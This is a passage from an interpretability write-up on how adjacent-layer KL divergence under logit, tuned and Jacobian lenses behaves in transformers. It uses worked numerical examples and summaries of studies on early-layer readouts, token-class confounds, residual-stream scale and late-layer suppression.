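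The default also affects the size of the KL. Suppose an early layer gives "the" 5% and "Rome" 0.001%, roughly in line with their frequencies. A later layer that raises "the" to 90% produces a KL of about 2.4 nats, while one that raises "Rome" to 90% produces about 10. The KL is larger for "Rome" because the rarer word starts from a much lower probability.

The top tokens in early layers depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens favors frequent tokens there, while the plain logit lens mostly gives tokens outside the thousand most frequent. They attribute the logit lens result to its failure to decode early states. They also checked whether the tuned lens exaggerates frequent tokens, and found that it gave each token about the same probability, on average, as the final layer does. But a lens that ignored its input and always predicted these average probabilities would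 also pass this test.

In a more informative second check, they trained a new tuned lens with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This makes a simple training bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The lens adjusts the hidden state rather than each token separately, so what it learns from other frequent words may also raise the probability of "the".

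### Numbers in two looped models

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) avoids the choice of lens by using looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Logan varied the number of loops at random during training, so the output after each loop is a prediction the model was trained to make. Logan then computed KL(p_i ‖ p_{i−1}) between successive loops, the counterpart of adjacent-layer KL, and recorded when it fell below a threshold.

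In the larger model, trained on educational web pages, white space reached the threshold after 3.58 loops on average, numbers after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. In a smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numbers came last. Logan suggests that the stories contain simple, recurring arithmetic that benefits from further computation, whereas numbers on web pages are often isolated facts the model can't work out. If so, the web numbers settle early because the model lacks the information to improve its predictions, and low KL accompanies an unconfident prediction. The two models also differ in size and in the number of loops they were trained with, so the data may not be the only cause.

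In the bigger model, the largest difference between classes is only 0.67 loops. Individual tokens vary more. With a threshold of 0.001 nats, about 27% had converged by the sixth loop, but a tenth were still changing at the eighth.

### Easy tokens are also confident ones

*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that function words in many languages are few, very frequent and tend to occur in predictable contexts. This makes the effects of word class, frequency and confidence hard to separate, so a difference between classes can appear even if class itself has no effect.

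Suppose the KL at some late layer is 0.01 nats when the final prediction is confident and 0.2 nats when it isn't, regardless of word type. If 80% of function words but only 30% of nouns are predicted confidently, the average KL is 0.048 nats for function words and 0.143 for nouns, so nouns would seem about three times as unstable.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, came closest to removing this confound. They studied whether the layers at which a model resolves a word help predict how long people take to read it, using ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and eight collections of English reading data. For each word they followed its surprisal, s_l = −ln p_l(word), through the layers with a tuned lens. Their "resolution depth" is the average position of the changes, weighted by size:

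D = Σ_l v_l |s_l − s_{l−1}| / Σ_l |s_l − s_{l−1}|, where v_l = (l − ½)/L

D is near 0 if all the change happens in the first layers and near 1 if it happens in the last.

Riccio and Maturo divided the words into ten groups by final surprisal and, within each group, compared the fifth that resolved latest with the fifth that resolved earliest. This comparison reversed the usual order, with the late words more frequent in 65 of the 80 combinations of model and collection and more often function words in 60. The typical shares of function words were close, at 55% of late words and 50% of early ones. In one collection, with GPT-2 XL, the most common late words included "and", "in", "to" and "of", the most common early words included "have", "is" and "was", and "the" was on both lists.

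Riccio and Maturo suggest that late words are ones that the nearby words leave open and the wider context decides, such as a preposition that starts a new phrase. The formula may also contribute. Suppose a rare word's surprisal falls from 12 nats to 4 in the first half of the network and then to 2, while a frequent word starts at 4, stays there for the first half and then also falls to 2. From the middle on, the two are identical, yet D is 0.35 for the rare word and 0.75 for the frequent one, because only the rare word had a large early drop. So the reversal doesn't show that function words have a higher adjacent-layer KL in late layers. (Riccio and Maturo also point out that the latest version of the tuned-lens paper calls the released lenses, which they used, severely undertrained. Gupta and colleagues relied on released lenses too.)

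Classes matched on final surprisal can still differ in entropy and token frequency, so a comparison of their adjacent-layer KL would need to hold both fixed. At each position, one would record the class of the model's final top token, that token's frequency in a large corpus, the entropy of the final distribution, and the adjacent-layer KL at every layer. One would then group positions with similar entropy and frequency into cells, such as those with a final entropy between 0.4 and 0.5 nats and a top token that occurs once or twice per 10,000 tokens. Within each cell, one would compare the classes' KL, then average the differences across cells, giving each cell the same weight for both classes.

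No noun is as frequent as "the", so some cells will contain only one class. The comparison therefore has to rely on rarer function words and common nouns, and its result holds only for those. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) provides part of the method, although it compares separately trained models rather than layers. It groups tokens by frequency, part of speech or final surprisal, and uses logarithmic bins for frequency and surprisal so that rare tokens get their own bins. When the tokenizer and the part-of-speech tagger split text differently, each token gets the tag that covers most of its characters.

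None of the studies above compared adjacent-layer KL across token classes while matching both final entropy and frequency. A simpler test would compare occurrences of a single word, such as "the", at similar final entropy. Class and frequency would then be the same, so any remaining difference in KL must come from the context.

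## Early layers: when the decoded distribution is not yet a prediction

Adjacent-layer KL measures how much a layer changed the prediction only if the distributions decoded before and after the layer are both predictions. In the early layers of many models, the logit lens doesn't produce a prediction. It always returns a distribution, because softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities, but this distribution may have nothing to do with what the model will output. The KL divergence between two such distributions is well defined, but it doesn't measure the stability of a prediction, whether it is high or low.

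This can happen in two ways. The model may already have information about the next token but store it along directions that the unembedding misreads, in which case a better lens would help. Or the model may not have worked out anything about the next token yet, and then there is nothing for a lens to find. (If a trained lens produces a good prediction anyway, the lens must have done some of the work.)

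### High values without a changed prediction

Suppose a model's state has only two numbers. At the output, the logit of "Rome" is twice the first number and the logit of "Paris" is twice the second. After layer 5, the information favoring "Rome" is in the second number, so the state is (0, 1.1). Layer 6 moves that information to the first number, which gives (1.1, 0). Both states lead to a final prediction of "Rome", but the logit lens decodes 90% for "Paris" after layer 5 and 90% for "Rome" after layer 6. The adjacent-layer KL is therefore 1.76 nats, the same as if the prediction had really reversed.

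The residual connection and weight decay discourage such moves but don't prevent them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

To measure how far the hidden states drift between layers, Belrose and colleagues computed the states' covariance matrix at each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix records how strongly each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The matrices become less similar as the layers get further apart, and the final layer's matrix often differs sharply from those just before it.

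In the same model, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such large values that they dominate the covariance. This alone can produce a high KL, because the lens normalises the state. Suppose a layer adds a component that is ten times as long as the rest of the state and raises the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" equally. Normalisation then shrinks the rest of the state about tenfold. The gap between the two logits falls from 2.2 to 0.22, the probability of "Rome" falls from 90% to 55%, and the adjacent-layer KL is 0.40 nats, although the layer did not change the part of the state that distinguishes the two cities.

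The logit lens's bias toward certain tokens can also be large. Belrose and colleagues averaged the decoded distributions of GPT-Neo-2.7B over all positions and compared them with the average output. For most layers, the KL divergence of the average output from the average decoded distribution was around 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats). The same divergence between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. When a bias of 4 to 5 bits disappears, the change adds to adjacent-layer KL.

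### What noise looks like

Suppose a lens gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a random logit from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the next layer's logits are a fresh random draw. With a vocabulary this large, the entropy is about ln 50,257 − s²/2 and the KL between the two layers is about s²:

| Standard deviation of the logits | Entropy, nats | Adjacent-layer KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
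| 0.02 | 10.82 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 10.82 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 4 |

In every row the two distributions are unrelated, and their top tokens almost certainly differ. Only the scale of the logits changes between rows, yet the first row would count as stable under a threshold of 0.0005 nats, while the last looks like a drastic revision.

Neighbouring layers aren't independent draws, since a layer only adds to the state. If the two sets of logits have a correlation of ρ, the KL is about s²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the KL in the last row falls from 4 nats to 0.4. This value gives some information about how much the layer changed the state, but it also depends on the scale of the logits, and neither of these is a prediction.

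Real readouts from early layers can resemble this kind of noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic) applied a new lens, the Jacobian lens (described below), to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured the excess kurtosis of the logits. This statistic is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few values lie far from the rest. It was near zero through the first third of the layers, where hardly any tokens stood out, and then rose.

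### Repeating the input

The KL divergence between adjacent layers can also be low because both decode to the token the model has just read. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Both models, like GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which probably contributes to this.

At the end of "The Colosseum is in the city of", such a lens might give "of" a probability of 99% after each of two adjacent layers. Almost any change in the remaining 1% then adds little to the KL. If "Rome" rises from 0.001% to 0.5% at the expense of the other tokens in that 1%, it becomes 500 times as likely, but the adjacent-layer KL is only 0.028 nats.

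When the repetition ends, the KL is misleadingly high. If the next layer replaces the 99% for "of" with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, the KL is 4.6 nats, even though no prediction has changed, because neither distribution is a prediction.

High entropy identifies a flat distribution, but entropy cannot distinguish a distribution concentrated on the input token from a confident prediction, because both have entropy close to zero. A study therefore also needs to report the probability of the input token at each layer.

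How many layers these problems affect depends on the model. The logit lens works relatively well on GPT-2, and so much early work used that model that the lens gained a better reputation than it would have on others. On a passage about the original transformer paper, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, even with an extended version of the lens that also runs the model's last layer. On that passage, about two thirds of the adjacent-layer KL values would involve at least one distribution that isn't a readable prediction.

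### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects the state before decoding it:

p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l can undo a change of basis. In the two-number example, it would swap the numbers after layer 5 and leave them alone after layer 6. The vector b_l supplies what the later layers add on average. The logit lens treats that addition as zero. If the later layers always add roughly the same vector, the model may depend on it, and leaving it out gives the unembedding a kind of input it never normally receives.

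The model itself stays fixed. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, which is the plain logit lens, and then adjusts both to minimise the average of

KL(p_L ‖ p_l)

over a large amount of text (250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each). The target is the model's own output, not the word that actually comes next. Belrose and colleagues chose it so that the lens has no incentive to learn facts about text that the model doesn't know.

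"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" evaluates the tuned lens mainly by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal of the real next token. A perplexity of 20 means the average surprisal is the same as if the lens had given each real next token a probability of 1/20. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at all depths in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its perplexity varied less between separately trained models.

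So the tuned lens is much better at predicting the output from an early state. But there are several reasons to doubt that adjacent-layer KL computed with it tracks the model's own changes.

The most serious problem is that training a lens to imitate the final output encourages it to predict that output from anything that correlates with it. Gurnee and colleagues saw this on a question that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after an intermediate step, "Mars". Their own lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers, whereas the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. They suggest that the tuned lens infers what kind of token the answer will be, here a colour, and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. A run of layers that all decode to "red" would have a low adjacent-layer KL, so the prediction would look stable even while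 the model was still computing which planet the question was about.

In the earliest layers, the tuned lens may hardly respond to the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its vectors for the vocabulary tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. When they removed the constant vector b_l, the KL between the two lenses' distributions fell to nearly zero. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came entirely from the constant, and they conclude that it ignores the input there. The hidden state still enters the sum, but a large enough constant would outweigh it. If neighbouring layers have similar constants, the lens would default to the same frequent tokens at each, which makes early layers look stable.

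### One map per layer

Each layer can reasonably have its own map, because if a layer only rotates the state, the next layer's map should undo the rotation and the KL should be zero. But training is never perfect, and any difference between the two maps that doesn't compensate for a change in the states adds to the KL.

One can separate the effects of the maps and the states by changing one at a time. Let T_l(h) be the distribution that layer l's map gives for a state h. Then KL(T_l(h_{l+1}) ‖ T_l(h_l)) measures the effect of changing only the state, and KL(T_{l+1}(h_l) ‖ T_l(h_l)) measures the effect of changing only the map. If the second value is about as large as the ordinary adjacent-layer KL, the ordinary value is weak evidence that the layer changed the prediction.

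Belrose and colleagues ran a related test on Pythia 12B by applying the map trained for one layer to the states of another. The loss usually rose only modestly for nearby layers, which suggests that neighbouring maps are close to interchangeable in most of that network. The exception was near the beginning, where maps trained on layers that have the two outlier dimensions worked less well on the layers before them.

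*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compares the maps of neighbouring layers directly. The study trained "representation lenses", affine maps with the same form and training target as the tuned lens, on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, it found the directions of the state that the map corrects most strongly and measured how well they align with the next layer's. The alignment increases over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stays nearly level through the middle and drops towards the end. Neighbouring maps therefore differ more in early layers than in the middle, so more of the adjacent-layer KL there could come from the maps.

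### A prediction after the first layer?

Lombardo and colleagues also report evidence that early layers contain predictions. In their two 32-billion-parameter models, the representation lens's top token after layer 1 matches the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The logit lens finds almost no matches until the last phase of the network. They conclude that the predictive information is present from the earliest layers, but in overlapping directions that the unembedding can't separate.

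A lens that always returned the same token could hardly reach 20%, since no single token is that common in ordinary text. So this lens does respond to the state, unlike the tuned lens in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. (The models differ, and probably the training too, so the two results needn't conflict.)

The state after layer 1 still contains the current token, and the lens may be able to predict the next token from that alone. Elhage and colleagues argue that even a model with no layers can learn which tokens tend to follow which. A trained matrix between the embedding and unembedding makes this easier. The lens could have learned from its 226 million training tokens that "York" follows "New", even if layer 1 computed nothing of the kind.

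Adjacent-layer KL means something different under each explanation. If the model has a rough prediction after layer 1, a change at layer 2 is a revision of that prediction. But if the lens supplies the prediction, the KL between the two layers mostly reflects how well each state preserves the identity of the current token. One could test this by training the same kind of lens on the embeddings, before any layer has run. If that lens also ranks the final token first at about 20% of positions, we can't infer anything about what layer 1 did from the result after it.

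### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' lens, the J-lens, avoids training against the output. It relies on the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that records how much each number in the final state would change if one slightly changed each number in an earlier state. They computed such matrices for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

J_l = average of ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{l,t} over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

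p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

With J_l as the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens again. (By default they compute the derivatives for the next-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

Neel Nanda explains how the Jacobian differs from the tuned lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned. The tuned lens is a trained map that finds what a state usually leads to, including what later layers will work out from it. In a context about basketball, that includes many associated ideas the model hasn't reached yet. The Jacobian gives the effect of a tiny push along one direction, too small to set off that later processing, so it should come closer to what the state contains now.

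Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that is not in the text and is not the answer. The J-lens found these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six, and the tuned lens came last. On questions with several steps, removing the J-lens's direction for such a concept from the state also changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

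That makes the J-lens attractive for studying early computation, but a poor basis for adjacent-layer KL. Its average includes effects on the current position and all later ones, so its distribution describes what the state disposes the model to say at some point, not what the model predicts next. Of the three lenses, it agreed least with the next-token output, and its KL to the final layer was higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, but it is a disadvantage for following the next-token prediction. The variant they also computed with t′ = t would suit that purpose better, although according to Nanda, variants limited to one position beat the logit lens only slightly in the paper's tests.

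Averaging also removes some effects completely. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of a direction in the averaged matrix is the product of three factors: the average size of its effect on the final state, how consistent this effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction favours "Rome" in half of all contexts and works equally strongly against it in the other half, its average effect is zero. A layer could write a large amount along this direction and change the output every time without affecting the adjacent-layer KL computed with the J-lens.

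Petrowitsch and colleagues noticed an artefact of the opposite kind when they used the lens to search fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B for hidden behaviours. The lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Tokens that rise regardless of the hidden state make neighbouring distributions more alike, which would lower adjacent-layer KL.

The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, gave better results. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights chosen to bring out the intermediate steps of a set of test questions. This may well find concepts more reliably, but the weights are not chosen to match next-token predictions.

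The J-lens also reveals little about the first layers, so this evidence doesn't settle what happens there. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its top tokens almost never include the model's next token, and no two of the three lenses agree. Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain such content but the averaged Jacobian fails to read it because so much non-linear processing lies between them and the output.

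### The dispute over GPT-2

Tests on small models have raised doubts about the J-lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's blog post, fitted it to GPT-2 medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) and found that it matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did. The post attributes this to a few directions that favour grammar and punctuation over content, which the averaged Jacobian amplifies about ten times as much as the residual connection does.

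The post's remedy is to replace J_l with J_l + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number. This improved the match at every layer. Some improvement is inevitable, because with a very large λ the normalisation leaves only the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275, so the Jacobian contributed something there. The difference is small, and the post warns that some sample sizes were as low as 32.

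The result on GPT-2 agrees with the paper on this measure, since Gurnee and colleagues found the same ranking of the two lenses in Sonnet 4.5 through most of the network. A test would contradict the paper's main claim only if it showed that the J-lens is no better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. GPT-2 medium may be too small to compute many such concepts.

Nanda and two colleagues tried this more relevant test on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to only 25 passages. They replicated the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer in the hidden state always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this part didn't show that the lens had found a separate intermediate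 step. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated.

The blog post's most useful finding for early layers may be that, with the same number of passages, the matrix for layer 4 had about four times the error of the one for layer 20. A J-lens that works well in the middle of a network can still be mostly noise near the start. The error falls with the square root of the number of passages, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many to be equally precise.

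### Checks before trusting an early value

A study that reports adjacent-layer KL for early layers should first show that the lens produces usable predictions there. The simplest way is to measure the lens's fit at each layer on held-out text and compare it with two baselines: a fixed distribution that gives every token its average probability, and a bigram table, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. A layer that doesn't beat the fixed distribution has no usable prediction. One that beats it but not the bigram table may contain no information beyond the current token.

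A good control for stability is to compare the later layer's distribution with the earlier layer's distribution at a randomly chosen position in another text. If the KL is about as low as it is for matching positions, the two layers' distributions are similar only because the lens produces nearly the same distribution everywhere.

One way to interpret a high KL is to replace what the layer adds to the state with a random vector of the same norm, decode the result and recompute the KL. If the real addition has no more effect than random ones, the high KL is evidence only of the addition's size. It is better to draw the random vectors with the same covariance as the layer's real additions, because a few dimensions can dominate the state.

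Repeating the measurement with a second lens can expose errors specific to one lens. If the logit lens shows a large change and the tuned lens shows almost none, the layer may have changed the basis of the representation, or the tuned lens may be predicting the final output before the model has computed it. Agreement between lenses is stronger evidence but not proof, because all the lenses here use the same unembedding and can share its faults.

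Interventions on the hidden state are the strongest check because they test how it affects the model's output through the remaining layers. In the two-number example, the logit lens associates the second number after layer 5 with "Paris". Setting this number to zero and running the remaining layers lowers the probability of "Rome" instead, so the logit lens is wrong. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens in a similar way. They searched for the directions that most influenced its readouts and removed them from the model's hidden states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output as well.

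Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. At each layer they measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states produced by the two unmixed embeddings. In the early layers, it moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one end or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that the change around this depth happens in the model and isn't just an artefact of the lens, although the inputs are artificial and the test concerns the word being read rather than the next one.

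If the early layers fail these checks, their values should be excluded from any average over depth. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and so 31 steps between adjacent layers. The first ten steps each have a KL of 4 nats because the lens decodes the states incorrectly, and the other 21 each have 0.1. The mean over all steps is 1.36 nats, and 95% of it comes from the first ten steps, where the decoded distributions are not yet predictions.

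## Late layers: sharpening, scale and the approach to the output

Unreadable states are much less of a problem in late layers, and the logit lens is exact at the last layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the logit lens with a tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The logit lens ranked the actual next token first in 8.6% of cases after the sixth layer, and the tuned lens did so in 16.2%. The figures were 34.4% and 37.3% after the eleventh layer, and both were 39.0% after the twelfth.

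This exactness also provides a check on the software. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of instructions not to use a certain word, applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. Normalisation usually includes learned weights, so a second pass distorts the logits and can produce a false jump in KL at the last step. The corrected version checks for every prompt that the last readout equals the model's real output.

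The KL divergence between adjacent late layers therefore compares two usable predictions, but it doesn't show why they differ. A high value can come from a new answer or from a change in confidence alone. A low value may mean that the prediction has settled, or only that the layer's update was small relative to the residual stream.

### Confidence without a new ranking

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) divides the network into four stages. The study covers 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

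| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings in context | A simple classifier can read word senses from the state, but the decoded distribution is still spread out |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | Entropy and KL to the final layer fall from about the midpoint |
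| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help and narrow the distribution | Neurons that suppress tokens become common |

Part of the evidence for the last stage comes from classifying MLP neurons by their effect on the logits. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and are most common about 85% of the way through the network. "Suppression neurons" strongly lower the logits of a few tokens and outnumber prediction neurons near the end. Lad and colleagues also took blocks of five layers and ran each layer in the block twice. When the block was in the second half of the network, the entropy of the final prediction fell.

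Entropy can fall even when the ranking of tokens changes. A neuron that lowers the probability of "Paris" can put "Rome" in first place, and the distribution may still become narrower. "Residual sharpening" therefore covers both changes in confidence and changes in the top prediction. Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may take different paths.

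*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which change the model's confidence and almost nothing else. They write mostly along directions that the unembedding ignores. This makes the state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it, and all the gaps between logits narrow by the same factor. If the added component is as long as the rest of the state and at right angles to it, that factor is √2. With two candidate tokens, a 90% prediction then falls to 83%, which gives an adjacent-layer KL of 0.026 nats and leaves the ranking unchanged.

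*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium. Output entropy fell by over 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. These neurons had been making the model less confident, so the last layers don't only sharpen predictions. In one example from *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" is the top token after "Abraham" from the first layer on, and the last MLP slightly lowers its probability. Joshi and colleagues found that overconfidence also falls late in Phi-2, when the answer has already settled.

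### A fixed addition to a growing vector

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, and adding a vector of a given length changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one. Normalisation removes the state's length, so only the change in direction affects the lens's output.

Suppose the state has two numbers, normalisation scales it to length 1, and the logit of "Rome" exceeds that of "Paris" by four times the second number. An early and a late layer both add (0, 1):

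| State before | State after | Turn | Probability of "Rome" | Adjacent-layer KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 27° | 50% → 86% | 0.28 |
| (20, 0) | (20, 1) | 3° | 50% → 55% | 0.005 |

The two layers added the same vector, but the KL is nearly 60 times lower in the second row. For small turns, KL is proportional to the square of the angle.

Growth in the length of the residual state can by itself make the KL between adjacent layers fall. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current state. By Pythagoras, the state has length √l after l layers, so the angle by which each layer turns the state shrinks roughly as 1/√l. The KL is roughly proportional to the square of that angle, so it shrinks as 1/l. Between layers 8 and 32 it would fall to a quarter of its value, even if the added vectors were random and the model never approached an answer.

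Csordás and colleagues explain why something like this happens in real models. Each part of a layer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so at the start of training all parts add vectors of about the same length, however long the stream has become. Later layers could learn larger weights to compensate, but weight decay discourages that. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of a layer's addition relative to the stream is fairly steady in the first half, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. Relatively short additions could therefore partly explain a low KL after the middle, and longer ones could partly explain a jump at the end.

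The pattern isn't universal. In the Qwen 3 models, especially the 14-billion-parameter model, the relative contribution of later layers stays more stable. In the largest GPT-2, the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, but the layers' outputs grow at about the same rate, so later layers can still change its direction as much.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) found that deep layers contribute little in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and they attribute this to normalising the input of each part of a layer. When they changed how the normalisation scales its output and trained models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, the deeper layers contributed more and pretraining results improved. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* also reports better use of depth in models that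 start training with few layers and have more added in the middle as training proceeds. If the way a model is trained can strengthen its late layers, weak late layers in other models do not show that the predictions could not have improved further.

The low KL in such cases is accurate, since the decoded prediction did change little. To see how much of the low value is due to scale, one can divide the KL by the squared angle between the two states, in radians. The result is 1.3 for the early layer in the example and 2.0 for the late one. The late layer's direction therefore mattered to the prediction at least as much as the early layer's, and its KL was low because the state turned so little.

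### Late changes of answer

*Darkness Visible* also recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks the actual next token highest. This happens at some layer for about 47% of tokens, but the model's final accuracy is 39%, so a later layer replaced a correct top token with a wrong one at about 8% of positions. Some of these early predictions were probably correct only by chance. At the last layer, 3.0% of tokens rank highest for the first time, including "second" in a prompt about the speed of light. Accuracy rises by only 1.7 points at that layer, so the layer must also lose the correct token at 1.3% of positions or more.

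Two 2026 studies looked for late suppression in particular tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". It used 10,000 prompts, balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3. Most models scored close to chance (33%), and several almost always answered "1".

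A linear classifier trained on the hidden states at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model in which positions were compared, the classifier's accuracy was consistently below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so part of the information is lost between the two positions.

To find out what happens to the rest, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. They tracked the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. The table gives the increase in this gap, in percentage points.

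| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP of the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer that the model had already computed. The gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one is weak evidence for this, because plain sharpening also widens it. If a layer doubles logits that give "1" 50%, "2" 30% and "3" 20%, the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If "2" is correct, the gap grows from 20 to 42 points, although the ranking stays the same. The gap is also certain to be positive at the final layer, because only cases where the model answers wrongly were selected. For states inside the network, Datta and colleagues seem to use the normalisation of the component that reads the state, whereas the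 standard lens always uses the final one. Part of the change they attribute to a component may therefore come from switching between normalisations.

A second experiment, which doesn't rely on the lens, saved the output of a single attention head from one prompt and inserted it into a run with a different word or letter. For most components with any effect, this moved the second run towards the first prompt's correct answer. For one head in Qwen2.5-3B, it moved the run 10 to 15% in the opposite direction. The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, and the model has 36 layers. The result supports the idea that some late components move the prediction away from the correct count, but it doesn't support the exact percentages.

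Rana's study of forbidden words provides clearer evidence. It gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", once normally and once with an instruction not to use that word. The model used it anyway in 624 cases. On 903 of the prompts, the model had given the word a probability of at least 80% without the instruction. These are the results for that group:

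| | The model obeyed (465 prompts) | The model used the word (438 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final probability with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |

According to the logit lens, the word has almost no probability up to layer 21 (layers are numbered from 0 to 27). With the instruction, its probability then rises in both groups. When the model obeys, the probability peaks around layer 25 and falls in the last two layers. Choosing the cases by outcome makes a low final probability likely, but it doesn't explain why the probability first rises and then falls.

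To test this causally, Rana took the state at the answer position from the run without the instruction and inserted it into the run with the instruction. For 125 prompts on which the model obeyed, inserting the state from after layer 27 raised the word's final probability by an average of 0.38, which is the difference between the two runs' outputs, since no layers follow. The rise was 0.24 with the state from after layer 26 and at most 0.07 with the state from after layer 25. In that last case, layers 26 and 27 removed nearly all of the advantage that the inserted state gave the word, presumably because they could still attend to the instruction at earlier positions. The late layers therefore do revise the prediction, at least in this model and on prompts with one-word answers.

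The word "suppression" can mislead, however, because the last layer's MLP raises the forbidden word's logit in both groups, by 9.7 when the model obeys and 12.4 when it doesn't. Attention lowers the logit by only 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. Most of the difference between the groups comes from the MLP raising the logit less when the model obeys. Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, a word whose logit rises by 9.7 still becomes less likely relative to any word whose logit rises by more.

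### Fitting a temperature

The simplest way to distinguish sharpening from revision is to compare the token rankings before and after the layer. Comparing all 50,000 tokens would mostly measure noise among improbable ones, so the comparison is better limited to tokens with a probability of at least, say, 1% in either distribution. However, comparing rankings doesn't measure how much of the KL is due to a change in confidence, especially if some tokens change places and others don't.

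For that, one can fit a temperature. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a way to calibrate a finished model: it divides all logits by one number T, which changes the entropy but not the ranking. Between neighbouring layers, one applies it to the earlier layer's logits z_l and looks for the T that brings them closest to the later prediction:

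q_T = softmax(z_l / T), with T > 0 chosen to minimise KL(p_{l+1} ‖ q_T)

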